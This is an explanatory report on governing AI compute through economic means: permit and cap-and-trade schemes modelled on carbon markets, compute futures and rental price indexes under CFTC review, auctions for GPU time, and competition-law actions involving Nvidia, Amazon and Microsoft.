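The company's utility, u, is its benefit after costs. The amount of compute it uses in a year is x, and a is the cost of each unit. The term x^(−k) stands for the model's errors, which fall as compute rises, and k sets how fast they fall. Utility is highest where one more unit reduces errors by exactly as much as it costs:

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

The scheme adds a permit price, b, for each unit of compute. A company that sells y units of its allotment earns by, and a negative y means that it buys. It can use and sell no more than F in total. Each unit it uses now costs a to run plus b for the permit. This is true even of free permits, because the company could have sold them. The best choice becomes:

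x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

If k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.01, the company uses √(1/0.01) = 10 units without the scheme and √(1/0.02), or about 7.07, with it. The size of the allotment doesn't affect how much compute the company uses, but it determines whether the company gains or loses.

| Case | Units used | Permits traded | Utility | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No scheme | 10 | none | −0.200 | |
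| Allotment of 10 | 7.07 | sells 2.93 | −0.183 | +0.017 |
| Allotment of 5 | 7.07 | buys 2.07 | −0.233 | −0.033 |

(Utility is always negative here because it counts only errors and costs.) The company breaks even with an allotment of about 8.3 units.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies use less compute under the scheme, and the algebra is right for any permit price above zero. But they choose the price instead of deriving it from a cap. Suppose the two companies in the table are the whole market and hold 15 permits between them. At a price of 0.01, the companies want only 14.14 permits, so the price falls to about 0.0078, where each company uses 7.5 units. If each had received 10 permits, neither would need to buy any. The price would be zero, and each would use 10 units, the same as without the scheme.

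The allocation formula makes this outcome likely because it gives more allowances to a company that uses more compute. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's two-year rolling average as a model for measuring output. Under this average, a company that meets the benchmark and uses one more unit gives up a permit now but gets a full permit back over the next two years. Apart from the delay, the permit costs it nothing, so it has no reason to use fewer than 10 units. A company that gets back 1.25 permits for each unit has a reason to use more, and with the numbers above, it would choose about 11.5 units.

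The total can also keep growing, which makes the scheme much closer to a credit programme than to a cap. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to get stricter each year and so reduce the total number of FLOP. But if companies' compute use grew 2.6 times in a year, as the world's raw AI computing power recently did, and the benchmark became 30% stricter, the regulator would issue 1.8 times as many allowances as the year before.

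I think the choice of FLOP as the measure of output is the biggest mistake.

A steelmaker receives permits for the steel it makes, not for the coal it burns. This formula instead allots permits by FLOP, so an AI company that rewrote its software to answer the same questions with half the FLOP would receive half as many permits. The scheme therefore rewards efficient chips and cooling but not efficient software. Allotting permits by answers or tokens would fix this, but companies could then pad their answers to get more permits.

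### Permits to build chips

A government could also require permits for making chips but not for using them. Plan A, a scenario that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends rather than predicts, includes such a scheme. Participating countries would let their total production of compute and robots grow at most fourfold a year, and would sell tradable permits to the highest bidders. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States' cap in 2032 would be 5 billion H100-equivalents. That is over 300 times the world total at the start of 2026.

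The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3 times a year, so the cap of four times a year would not restrict growth at that pace. It would matter in the scenario's economy, where AI and robots speed up production.

Plan A would pay the permit revenue to citizens as a dividend. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat this as equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. They add that the scheme would be harder to evade than an ordinary capital tax, because companies must buy permits before they build anything.

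According to the review, the United States and China probably could not agree on how to divide the cap. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has. Ordinary computers are another gap. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A's options would include permits for consumer chips, or a redesign that makes them useless for AI training, if their production looked likely to roughly double.

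### Risk-weighted permits for training

The economist Joel Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits for large training runs. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of a model's capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for those runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse. Their findings would set a risk multiplier, which raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs. Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the scheme. Some of the revenue from auctioning permits could pay for auditors and evaluation in countries that lack them.

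Christoph gives no formula, but the simplest version would be:

permits needed = compute × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10^24 FLOP and costs $1 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 100 permits before any multiplier is applied. With a multiplier of 0.8, the developer needs 80 permits and pays $80 million. With a multiplier of 1.5, it needs 150 and pays $150 million. The developer would therefore be willing to spend up to $70 million on safeguards that lowered its multiplier from 1.5 to 0.8. For comparison, renting the H100s for such a run would cost about $190 million at $2.74 an hour.

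This incentive depends on the permit price. If permits cost $50,000 each, better safeguards would save the developer only $3.5 million. The multipliers also determine how much training the cap allows. A cap of 1,200 permits allows 15 such runs at a multiplier of 0.8, but only 8 at 1.5. Lenient evaluators would therefore increase the amount of training allowed without a vote to change the cap.

Christoph does not say who would choose the evaluators, pay them or turn their findings into a multiplier. If developers paid, they could look for a lenient evaluator. They could also prepare a model for the known tests without making it safer in use. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a multiplier set in advance has to rely on the developer's plans and earlier models, while one set afterwards comes too late to prevent a dangerous training run.

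Christoph compares the scheme to rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, but that precedent is less reassuring than he suggests. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank using the standard approach had to hold $8 of capital against an ordinary $100 loan to a company without a credit rating, but only $1.60 against $100 of top-rated mortgage securities. The issuers of those securities paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the ratings proved badly wrong in the 2008 financial crisis.

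Official benchmarks attract lobbying too. The Brussels Times' *EU emissions trading benchmark overhaul may shield industry from cost surge* describes how the European Commission must consult the public and national governments when it updates the benchmarks for free carbon permits. A risk multiplier would be easier to dispute than a figure for carbon per tonne of steel.

Developers might also split a run into pieces that fall below the threshold, as Christoph acknowledges. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute that goes into developing a model, including work that the final version did not strictly need. Even with perfect accounting, a developer with poor safeguards could go ahead if it bought enough permits. A government that considers a run unacceptable needs a rule against it, because a multiplier only makes it more expensive.

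### What carbon markets showed

The EU gave out too many permits at the start. When the first verified emissions figures appeared in the spring of 2006, companies learned they had more permits than they needed, and the price fell by more than half within weeks. Companies could not bank these permits for use after 2007, so they were almost worthless by the end of that year. A recession then created another surplus, and prices stayed low for much of the following decade.

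The EU responded by tightening the cap and creating a market stability reserve, which withholds permits from auction when too many are in circulation and releases them when supply is tight. The EU has removed over 3 billion permits since 2023, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). A 2023 revision aimed to cut emissions under the scheme to 62% below their 2005 level by 2030, according to the European Parliament. Christoph reports that these emissions have fallen by roughly 47%. The scheme clearly survived its early failures, though recessions and subsidies for renewable energy also reduced emissions.

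Governments can loosen a cap as well as tighten it. Under the existing rules, the cap in the EU emissions trading system would have reached zero around 2040, according to Linklaters' *EU ETS Commission publishes proposal for the revised emissions trading system*. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting it by 3.7% a year from 2031 to 2035 and by 1.7% a year from 2036 to 2040. Both percentages are of a fixed historical amount, so the cuts would total 27% of that amount over ten years, compared with 44% if the 2028 to 2030 rate continued.

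The proposal would also give manufacturers €6 billion in extra free permits, S&P Global (2026) reported. In October, negotiators provisionally agreed to let the reserve hold 700 million allowances, up from 400 million, before it cancels any, according to EUROMETAL's *The EU has reached a provisional agreement on changes to the ETS* (2026). A leaked compromise in November contained further concessions on free permits and international credits. Environmental groups criticised these concessions, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

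A compute scheme would face similar pressure. Companies would lobby for generous allotments at the start, when the regulator knew least about their needs. If the permit price then collapsed, the rewards for efficiency in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme and for safety in Christoph's would collapse too.

### Where compute differs from carbon

For a permit scheme, compute has the advantage over carbon that cloud companies already measure it and bill for it by the hour. But the harm from compute depends on how people use it, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming whoever emits it. Christoph himself writes that "compute is not harm" and sees permits as one layer among several.

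A compute cap would also have to shrink much faster than a carbon cap. If output per unit of computing power kept growing 1.8-fold a year, the rate Li found, a regulator would have to cut the cap by 44% a year to keep total output steady. The EU's carbon cap currently shrinks by 4.3% of its historical baseline each year, and even that has proved politically difficult.

A cap may itself speed up this progress in efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to design models that need less compute. They count this in favour of their scheme, and it supports their claim that scarcity encourages efficiency. But for a government that wants to slow AI down, the same evidence suggests that a cap would become less effective as companies adapted to it.

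Banking, or saving permits for later years, could defeat the purpose of a cap on compute, though it is mostly harmless for carbon because warming depends largely on total emissions over many years. A developer that received 100 permits a year could save them for four years and then use all 400 to train one model. Permits that expire would prevent this, but the EU's first carbon permits lost nearly all their value partly because companies could not keep them. A separate limit on the size of any single training run would be safer.

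The market for frontier compute would also have very few buyers, because only a handful of companies train the largest models. The EU scheme, by comparison, covers thousands of power plants and factories. A rich developer could buy more permits than it needed to keep rivals out, and an auction designed to maximise total value would not necessarily prevent this. *Reducing Inefficiency in Carbon Auctions with Imperfect Competition* (2019) analyses simple auctions for markets with few bidders, and one of its designs sells licences to at most one firm. For frontier AI, that would give a single company control over the largest training runs. A regulator could limit each company's share of the permits, but the limit would block some of the trades that make cap-and-trade cheaper than a fixed quota for each company.

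## Compute futures, price indexes and auctions

Chip-hours can already be traded without a government cap, but buyers and sellers negotiate most large deals in private. A developer that will need 1,000 accelerators next summer has no public way to lock in a price today. Exchanges and start-ups are trying to change this with price indexes, futures and auctions.

A future is a contract whose value depends on a price at a later date. A farmer can sell wheat futures in spring to lock in a price for the autumn harvest, and a baker can buy them to lock in the price of wheat. Compute futures would let companies that rent out chips and developers that rent them lock in prices in the same way.

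### Why chip-hours are hard to trade

Nobody can store an hour of computing. If a chip stands idle from noon to one, its owner has lost that hour for good.

Storage ties the future price of most commodities to the present one. If oil costs $70 a barrel, and financing and storing a barrel for a year costs $6, the one-year futures price can't stay much above $76. If it rose higher, traders would buy oil now, store it and sell it through the futures market. Chip-hours can't be stored, so their futures price could rise far above today's rent if traders expected a shortage.

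Electricity has the same problem, but exchanges trade electricity futures, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures in the United States, cites electricity as a precedent. But chip-hours differ from one another, whereas a megawatt-hour at a given point on the grid is the same whichever plant generated it. A thousand H100s on a fast network in one building can train a large model together, while a thousand scattered ones would spend much of their time waiting for data. Customers also care which country the chips are in, what software comes with them and how often the machines fail. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) takes the preliminary view that compute may not yet be uniform or widely traded enough for a normal futures market.

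Chips also age quickly. A contract on H100 rents in late 2029 would track a seven-year-old chip. The chip might be nearly worthless by then, or still in demand, as older chips were in 2026. Exchanges would have to add contracts for newer chips, and each addition would split trading further.

### How a rental index works

A futures contract that pays out in cash needs an agreed price to settle against. An index provider collects rental prices, adjusts them to a standard product, removes outliers and averages the rest. Silicon Data, a start-up, publishes daily indexes for the H100 and B200. Its data come from cloud companies, private rentals and data centres that house other companies' machines, according to 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026). Markets Media's *CME, Silicon Data Offer First Compute Futures* (2026) describes the indexes as benchmarks for on-demand rates, the price of renting without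 a long commitment.

The adjustments involve judgement. Suppose a provider charges $3.40 an hour for an H100 with a fast network, and the index provider values the network at 30 cents, so the rent enters the index as $3.10. If customers pay 50 cents extra for the network, that entry is 20 cents too high.

The choice of prices matters even more, since advertised H100 rates can be well above the rents in actual deals ($3.53 against $2.74 in mid-October). Most of the money is in large private contracts, whose terms few outsiders see. The CFTC's request cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI compute installed at the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. A range that wide makes it hard to know what a representative rent would be.

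A small sample is also cheap to distort. Suppose an index averages the prices of 10,000 chip-hours a day, all rented at $3.00, and a trader holds futures covering 7.3 million chip-hours. If the trader rents another 1,000 chip-hours a day at $4.00, the average rises to $3.09. The trader overpays by $1,000 a day, or about $30,000 over a month, and gains about $660,000 on the futures. Using the median would prevent this, but a seller that supplies most of the sample could still distort the index.

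Compute providers could influence an index in subtler ways. The CFTC asks what would stop one from changing an advertised rate that feeds the index, moving capacity to or from a platform the index covers, or timing its deals to fall inside or outside the measurement period. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, says related companies could also trade with each other to create an appearance of demand, 金融界 reports.

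Something similar happened with Libor, an interest rate based on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars depended on it, and traders at several banks persuaded colleagues to skew the estimates. The CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for this in 2012.

A trustworthy index would have uses outside finance. For example, under Senator Wyden's proposed receipts tax, the tax authority could use an index to assign a rent to developers that use their own chips. That would give large developers a reason to want the index low.

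### The CME contracts

CME Group, which owns several of the main US futures exchanges, announced in August 2026 that it would launch futures on Silicon Data's two indexes on 5 October, "pending regulatory review" (CME Group (2026) made the announcement jointly with Silicon Data). The terms appear in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026):

| Term | H100 and B200 contracts |
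| --- | --- |
| Size | 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month |
| Smallest price change | 1 cent an hour, or $7.30 a contract |
| Settlement | Cash |
| Dates | 36 consecutive monthly contracts |
| End of trading | Last business day of the contract month |
| Block trades | At least 5 contracts, reported within 15 minutes |

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes. The notice includes no position limit, which is a cap on the number of contracts one trader can hold.

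Block trades are deals that two parties negotiate privately and then report to the exchange. At $3.00 an hour, five contracts are worth only $10,950. Almost any company with a real need to hedge could therefore trade outside the public order book, although other traders would learn the price soon afterwards.

The contracts did not launch on time. On 21 September the CFTC told CME that they raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, still hoped in late October for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). On 4 November CME agreed to extend the review by at least another 60 days, so trading can't begin before early 2027.

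In its letter of 4 November, CME asked, as a condition, that no other regulated exchange list a similar contract during the extension, 金融界 reports. Traders tend to gather where others already trade, so the first exchange to open might keep most of the business. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) and Architect are developing rival contracts on different indexes, according to Chmiel (2026) in *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*. Architect and another exchange, Nodal, were still seeking approval in mid-November, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*.

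Online platforms sell chip-hours for immediate use, and Duffy complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a product similar to CME's (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

### A worked hedge

Suppose the CME contracts have launched, and a developer plans to rent 1,000 H100s for one month, or 730,000 chip-hours. At the futures price of $3.00 per chip-hour, it expects to pay $2.19 million. It buys 1,000 contracts to protect itself against a rise in prices.

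If rents rise to $3.60, the developer's bill rises by $438,000 to $2.628 million. Its contracts gain the same amount (60 cents × 730 hours × 1,000), so its net cost is still $2.19 million. A company that isn't a CME member would pay $6,850 in fees to buy the contracts and settle them in cash, about 0.3% of the rent.

The hedge is perfect here only because the developer's own rent moved exactly with the index. In general:

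rent after hedging = own rent − (index at settlement − futures price paid)

| Own rent | Index | Rent bill | Gain on futures | Net cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $3.60 | $3.60 | $2,628,000 | $438,000 | $2,190,000 |
| $3.90 | $3.60 | $2,847,000 | $438,000 | $2,409,000 |
| $3.30 | $3.60 | $2,409,000 | $438,000 | $1,971,000 |
| $3.00 | $2.40 | $2,190,000 | −$438,000 | $2,628,000 |

The basis is the difference between the developer's rent and the index. In the last row, the developer's rent stayed the same but the index fell, so the developer lost $438,000 on the hedge. A company with a fixed-price rental contract can lose money this way if it buys futures.

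How much a hedge can help depends on ρ, the correlation between changes in the developer's rent and changes in the index. The best possible hedge leaves √(1 − ρ²) of the original volatility, so a correlation of 0.8 still leaves 60%. If the rent and the index are equally volatile, the best hedge at that correlation is 800 contracts rather than 1,000. Nobody can estimate the correlation well for most developers yet, because there is little history of comparable rents.

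Companies that buy model output face a bigger mismatch between H100 futures and their costs. If rents rise by 20% but better software gets 80% more tokens from each chip-hour, the compute cost of a token falls by a third, even though H100 futures gain value. The Hyperliquid Policy Center, which represents a crypto trading platform, wants the CFTC to allow futures on token prices as well, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026). It also favours perpetual futures, which never expire and are popular in crypto trading.

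Cash-settled futures don't deliver any chips. During the 2026 shortage, a developer could have made money on futures and still waited a year for the computing time it needed.

### What auctions could add

In July 2025 OneChronos and Auctionomics announced that they would build an exchange for GPU computing time. OneChronos runs an electronic market for US shares that matches orders in a rapid series of auctions. Paul Milgrom, who shared the 2020 Nobel prize in economics, co-founded Auctionomics, which designs auctions. He also helped design the auction in which the US government bought airwaves from television stations and sold them to mobile companies for $19.8 billion in 2017.

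Their approach uses combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can bid on packages. Suppose a provider is selling 1,000 chips for each of two consecutive weeks. Developer A needs both weeks for a training run and would pay $1 million for the pair but nothing for one week alone. Developer B would pay $450,000 for the first week, and Developer C would pay $600,000 for the second. Together, B and C would pay $1.05 million, so the chips are worth more to them than to A.

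If the provider sells the weeks one at a time, A has to outbid B before it knows what the second week will cost. Once A has paid $450,000, it would rather outbid C at $600,000 than be left with a useless week. A then pays $1.05 million in total for two weeks worth $1 million to it. A more cautious developer would bid low and might lose the chips even when it valued them most.

In a combinatorial auction, A makes a single all-or-nothing bid of $1 million. Software compares the possible combinations of bids and picks B and C, so A pays nothing. Bidders can also list alternatives of which they want only one, such as 1,000 H100s in Texas or 450 faster chips in Ohio. A company negotiating with one provider at a time can ask for a package, but it can't compare its offer with everyone else's, and if it tries to combine capacity from several sellers, it risks getting only part of what it needs.

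Just twenty separate blocks of chip-hours can form over a million packages, so a workable auction has to restrict the bids or use software that finds a good answer without checking every package. Package prices are also hard to use in an index, since a price of $1 million for two weeks doesn't show how much the buyer paid for each week. Still, auction prices are better evidence than advertised rates because they come from real bids.

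The harder problem is getting enough chips into the auction. Providers had little unsold capacity in 2026, and the largest developers commit to compute years ahead. An auction of only the leftover capacity could help small buyers find a few hundred chips, but buyers and sellers might learn little from its prices about the contracts that matter most to the industry.

### What the CFTC supervises

An exchange can list a new futures contract by certifying that the contract complies with the law or by asking the CFTC to approve it. Either way, the exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". For a cash-settled contract, the CFTC's guidance is to consider whether the settlement price is reliable, public and timely, and whether the underlying market has enough trading. Exchanges must also monitor trading and be able to punish traders who break their rules.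 The CFTC can bring cases against people who manipulate the underlying market, but it doesn't license compute providers or set rental prices.

In August, the CFTC asked for advice on applying these tests to compute but proposed no new rules. Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the agency had received over 100 responses by late October. One of the most important questions was whether to allow a contract based on price data that the CFTC may be unable to see or verify.

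None of this gives the CFTC control over how anyone uses compute. A futures contract on H100 rents pays the same whether renters use the chips to design medicines or break into computer networks. A position limit would restrict how many contracts a trader holds, but not how many chips the trader rents. Brokers have to check who their futures customers are, mainly to prevent money laundering, but those customers may never use the chips, and a developer that doesn't trade futures doesn't go through the checks.

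### Financing costs and thin markets

Supporters expect futures to make data centres cheaper to finance. Don Wilson, the founder of the trading firm DRW, says they would reduce capital costs (Kutler, 2026, *Can't Get Enough 'Compute'?*). Lending would be safer if a compute provider sold futures to lock in its income, or if a lender used them to protect itself against a fall in the value of the chips that secure a loan.

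Suppose a provider borrows $25 million to buy 1,000 H100s, and hedging lowers its interest rate from 12% to 10%. The provider saves $500,000 a year, or 5.7 cents per chip-hour if the chips run continuously. That is about 2% of an hourly rent of $2.74 per chip.

The saving is plausible, but selling futures creates a new risk because traders must cover their losses in cash each day. To hedge 1,000 chips for three years, the provider would sell 36,000 monthly contracts. If futures prices then rose by 60 cents across all 36 months, it would owe about $15.8 million, or 63% of what the chips cost, almost immediately, while the higher rents would arrive over three years. A large cloud company could find the cash, but a small provider might need another loan, which would reduce the saving. Contracts two or three years ahead may also attract few traders, and lenders care most about those later years.

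The White House's 2025 AI plan recommends better financial markets for compute to help start-ups and academics get access to it. Futures could help a start-up plan its budget, but it would need spare cash to cover losses on them. CFTC chairman Michael Selig goes much further, saying that "America cannot win the AI race without a robust derivatives market for compute", as Markets Media reported. His claim is hard to believe, because American companies built most of the world's AI computing capacity without such a market.

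Many of the people arguing on either side have money at stake. DRW backs Silicon Data and plans to trade the CME contracts with three teams. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals would very likely face manipulation, because the markets are small and cheap to move. Compute Desk is raising money to build its own indexes, but Bahou's warning is still convincing because its reasoning doesn't depend on who makes it.

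The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that without a US futures market, trading could move to scattered or offshore platforms, where the CFTC would have less oversight. That is a reason to approve a sound contract soon, but the benefits of hedging depend on an index that tracks what companies actually pay. A few months' delay would do little harm compared with a contract tied to an inaccurate index, particularly because developers and providers can already fix prices by signing longer rental contracts.

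If futures do reduce financing costs, providers will probably build more data centres. That helps a government that wants cheaper and more plentiful compute, but it works against a tax on compute meant to slow AI down. The 5.7-cent saving in the example would offset more than two thirds of a 3% tax on a $2.74 rent.

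## Competition law and public computing programmes

Futures can protect a developer from changes in the price of compute, but not from a supplier powerful enough to set that price or decide who gets served first. Governments can address this power mainly through competition law, which can stop a dominant company from shutting out its rivals, and public computing programmes, which give researchers and small companies another way to get chips.

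### How power spreads along the supply chain

In the United States and the European Union, a company may legally dominate a market, but it breaks the law if it uses its position to keep competitors out of that market or a neighbouring one.

A dominant chipmaker can use bundled discounts to exclude rivals that sell networking equipment. Suppose it charges $30,000 for an accelerator and $5,000 for the networking equipment that goes with it. A rival sells equally good equipment for $4,000, and the equipment costs either company $3,000 to make. The chipmaker then offers the chip and its own equipment together for $32,000. A customer who wants the rival's equipment still has to pay $30,000 for the chip, so the rival must charge less than $2,000 to win the sale. It would lose money at that price despite being as efficient as the chipmaker. Competition authorities check for this kind of effect to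 separate harmful discounts from ordinary ones.

A company that controls chips can protect that business by also controlling networking, because customers with an independent source of networking can more easily mix in another company's accelerators. This is the best reply to the well-known objection that the company could just charge more for its chips without taking over networking. Chips and networks designed together may also work better.

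A supplier can also require customers to buy only from it. In a shortage, it may not need a contract to achieve this, because customers facing a year's wait for chips may avoid a rival's products for fear of losing their place in the queue.

Switching costs keep customers with Nvidia even when it makes no threats. Most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, and have to adapt it for other chips. If rival chips are 25% cheaper for the same work, a company that spends $2 million a year on compute saves $500,000 a year by switching. If rewriting its software costs $1.5 million, it needs three years to recover the money, and by then the chips are old. A company that spends $2 billion a year saves $500 million, so it recovers the cost of even a $100 million rewrite in under three months. CUDA therefore ties small customers to Nvidia much more tightly than the largest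 developers.

Cloud companies have charged customers to move their data to another provider. At an illustrative 5 cents a gigabyte, moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) costs $50,000. That is less than the roughly $66,000 it costs to rent 1,000 H100s for a day at $2.74 an hour each, so rewriting software that depends on one cloud's own features probably costs an AI developer more than the transfer fee.

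Finally, a supplier can invest in its customers. Suppose Nvidia puts $1 billion into a cloud company, which spends it all on Nvidia chips. At a gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost Nvidia about $250 million to supply, so it seems to get a $1 billion stake for a quarter of the price. A rival with a 50% margin would pay twice as much for the same stake. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing for smaller AI clouds could expose it to an antitrust suit.

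This argument is weaker in a shortage, because if Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else for cash, the stake costs it the full $1 billion. The financing also helps companies such as CoreWeave compete with Amazon and Microsoft. The effect on competition depends largely on whether the money comes with conditions, such as a promise not to buy other companies' chips.

### The cases against Nvidia

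Competition authorities from the G7 countries met in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss the key inputs to AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026). They have opened many inquiries into AI chips but completed few.

An authority usually has to show that a company is dominant, and whether it is depends on which products the authority counts as part of the market. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites merger reviews in which the European Commission put Nvidia's share of discrete data-centre graphics processors above 80% to 90%. Its share falls to about two thirds if the market includes chips designed by Google and Amazon. The Capitol Forum's *EU Nvidia Scrutiny Intensifies with New Questions on Data Center Components* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked companies how to define data-centre products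 and whether the components are equivalent to similar ones used elsewhere. Such questions are an early step and may not lead to charges.

France has gone further, with investigators raiding Nvidia's local offices in September 2023. The French competition authority's head of investigations said in July 2026 that the inquiry was nearly over. The Next Web's *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* describes the main concerns as developers' dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. An analysis in Tech Policy Press adds unfair contract terms and discrimination between customers to the risks the authority has raised.

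If the French investigators issue formal charges, Nvidia can respond in writing and at a hearing, and a separate panel then decides the case. The panel could order changes in conduct, accept binding promises or fine Nvidia up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue. If revenue continued at the pace of the October 2026 quarter, the maximum fine would be about $46 billion, though authorities rarely impose it. An order to make CUDA work with other companies' chips might matter more to competitors than a fine, but it would be hard to supervise because Nvidia updates the software constantly.

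The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, stakes in other companies and sales methods, including whether it pressured buyers. By late October the department had not announced a case.

China's case shows how competition law can become part of a trade dispute. In 2020 its regulator set seven conditions when it approved Nvidia's $7 billion purchase of Mellanox, whose networking equipment lets thousands of processors work together. According to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* (2026), five of the conditions are public and cover bundling, supply, compatibility with other products, open-source software and the protection of information. Nvidia had to keep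 supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms.

US export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips in China. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the Mellanox conditions and China's competition law. Nvidia told investors that the finding concerns its compliance with the US controls. If so, Nvidia could not satisfy both governments by changing its commercial behaviour.

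Fortune (2025) reported that China could fine Nvidia 1% to 5% of its previous year's sales there. On sales of about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, that would be $170 million to $850 million, which Nvidia could easily afford. In November 2025, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (White House, 2025) said China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies. A year later, the regulator had still not published a final conclusion on Nvidia, according to *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026).

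The lawmaker in that headline is John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China. He says Nvidia also agreed, to get the deal approved, to keep important technology outside the United States. Nobody has established whether this was one of the two secret conditions.

### Cloud services

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) allows the Commission to impose duties on large platforms, called "gatekeepers", without first proving that they abused their position. A company normally qualifies if it meets a financial threshold and has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business customers a year in the EU. Cloud companies had not been subject to these rules because they mainly sell to businesses, which makes it hard to count the people who use their services.

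The Commission can also designate a company after an investigation, and it opened two such investigations in November 2025. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists evidence of high switching costs and concludes that AI tools and partnerships "have become a decisive factor in cloud procurement". Kirkwood's *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (2026) reports that the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure on 8 December 2026.

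Amazon and Microsoft now have six months to comply. They must let customers transfer data continuously and in real time, and must not make it harder to switch between software services offered through their clouds. They could face fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. Separately, the EU's Data Act bans charges for switching provider from 12 January 2027.

Kirkwood points out that lawmakers wrote few of the DMA's duties with cloud computing in mind, and the Commission is still examining in a third investigation whether those duties are adequate. The duties may do little for AI developers while accelerators are scarce, because a customer who can move all its data to another provider still needs that provider to have accelerators available.

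The UK chose a lighter approach. In July 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA's) *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which lets it set special rules for a company. In March 2026, however, the CMA decided not to open strategic market status investigations into cloud services for now, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise.

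The CMA instead accepted non-binding promises from both companies on data-transfer fees and compatibility, Tech Policy Press reports. In May it opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software. *CMA opens Microsoft SMS probe over cloud & AI power* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the investigation covers bundling and licence terms that may make it harder for rival clouds and AI companies to compete.

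Voluntary promises can take effect quickly, but the CMA can't fine a company for breaking them. The EU should provide a useful comparison over the next year, since the same two companies will face binding duties there.

### Partnerships and hires that are not quite mergers

Merger control lets an authority act before a company gains power, so it can be more effective than a later case. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later, after regulators elsewhere had also objected. Because the companies never merged, no authority had to supervise how a combined company treated its competitors.

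Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers are harder to stop than acquisitions because the developer usually stays independent. An FTC staff report of January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some investors also got rights to be consulted on decisions or to receive sensitive information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could deprive rivals of compute, but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

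The CMA let the same partnerships go ahead after deciding that it could not investigate them as mergers. It reached this conclusion about Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic in 2024, and about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in March 2025. In the second case, it found that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. These decisions are better evidence of the limits of merger law than of the partnerships being harmless, because a contract to buy compute can shape a developer's choices without transferring control.

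Companies can also license a rival's technology and hire its leaders instead of buying the company. Nvidia did this with the chip start-up Groq in 2025. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose the arrangement to avoid a merger review, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). Reports differ on the price. The Next Web puts it at $20 billion, while *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) gives $17 billion.

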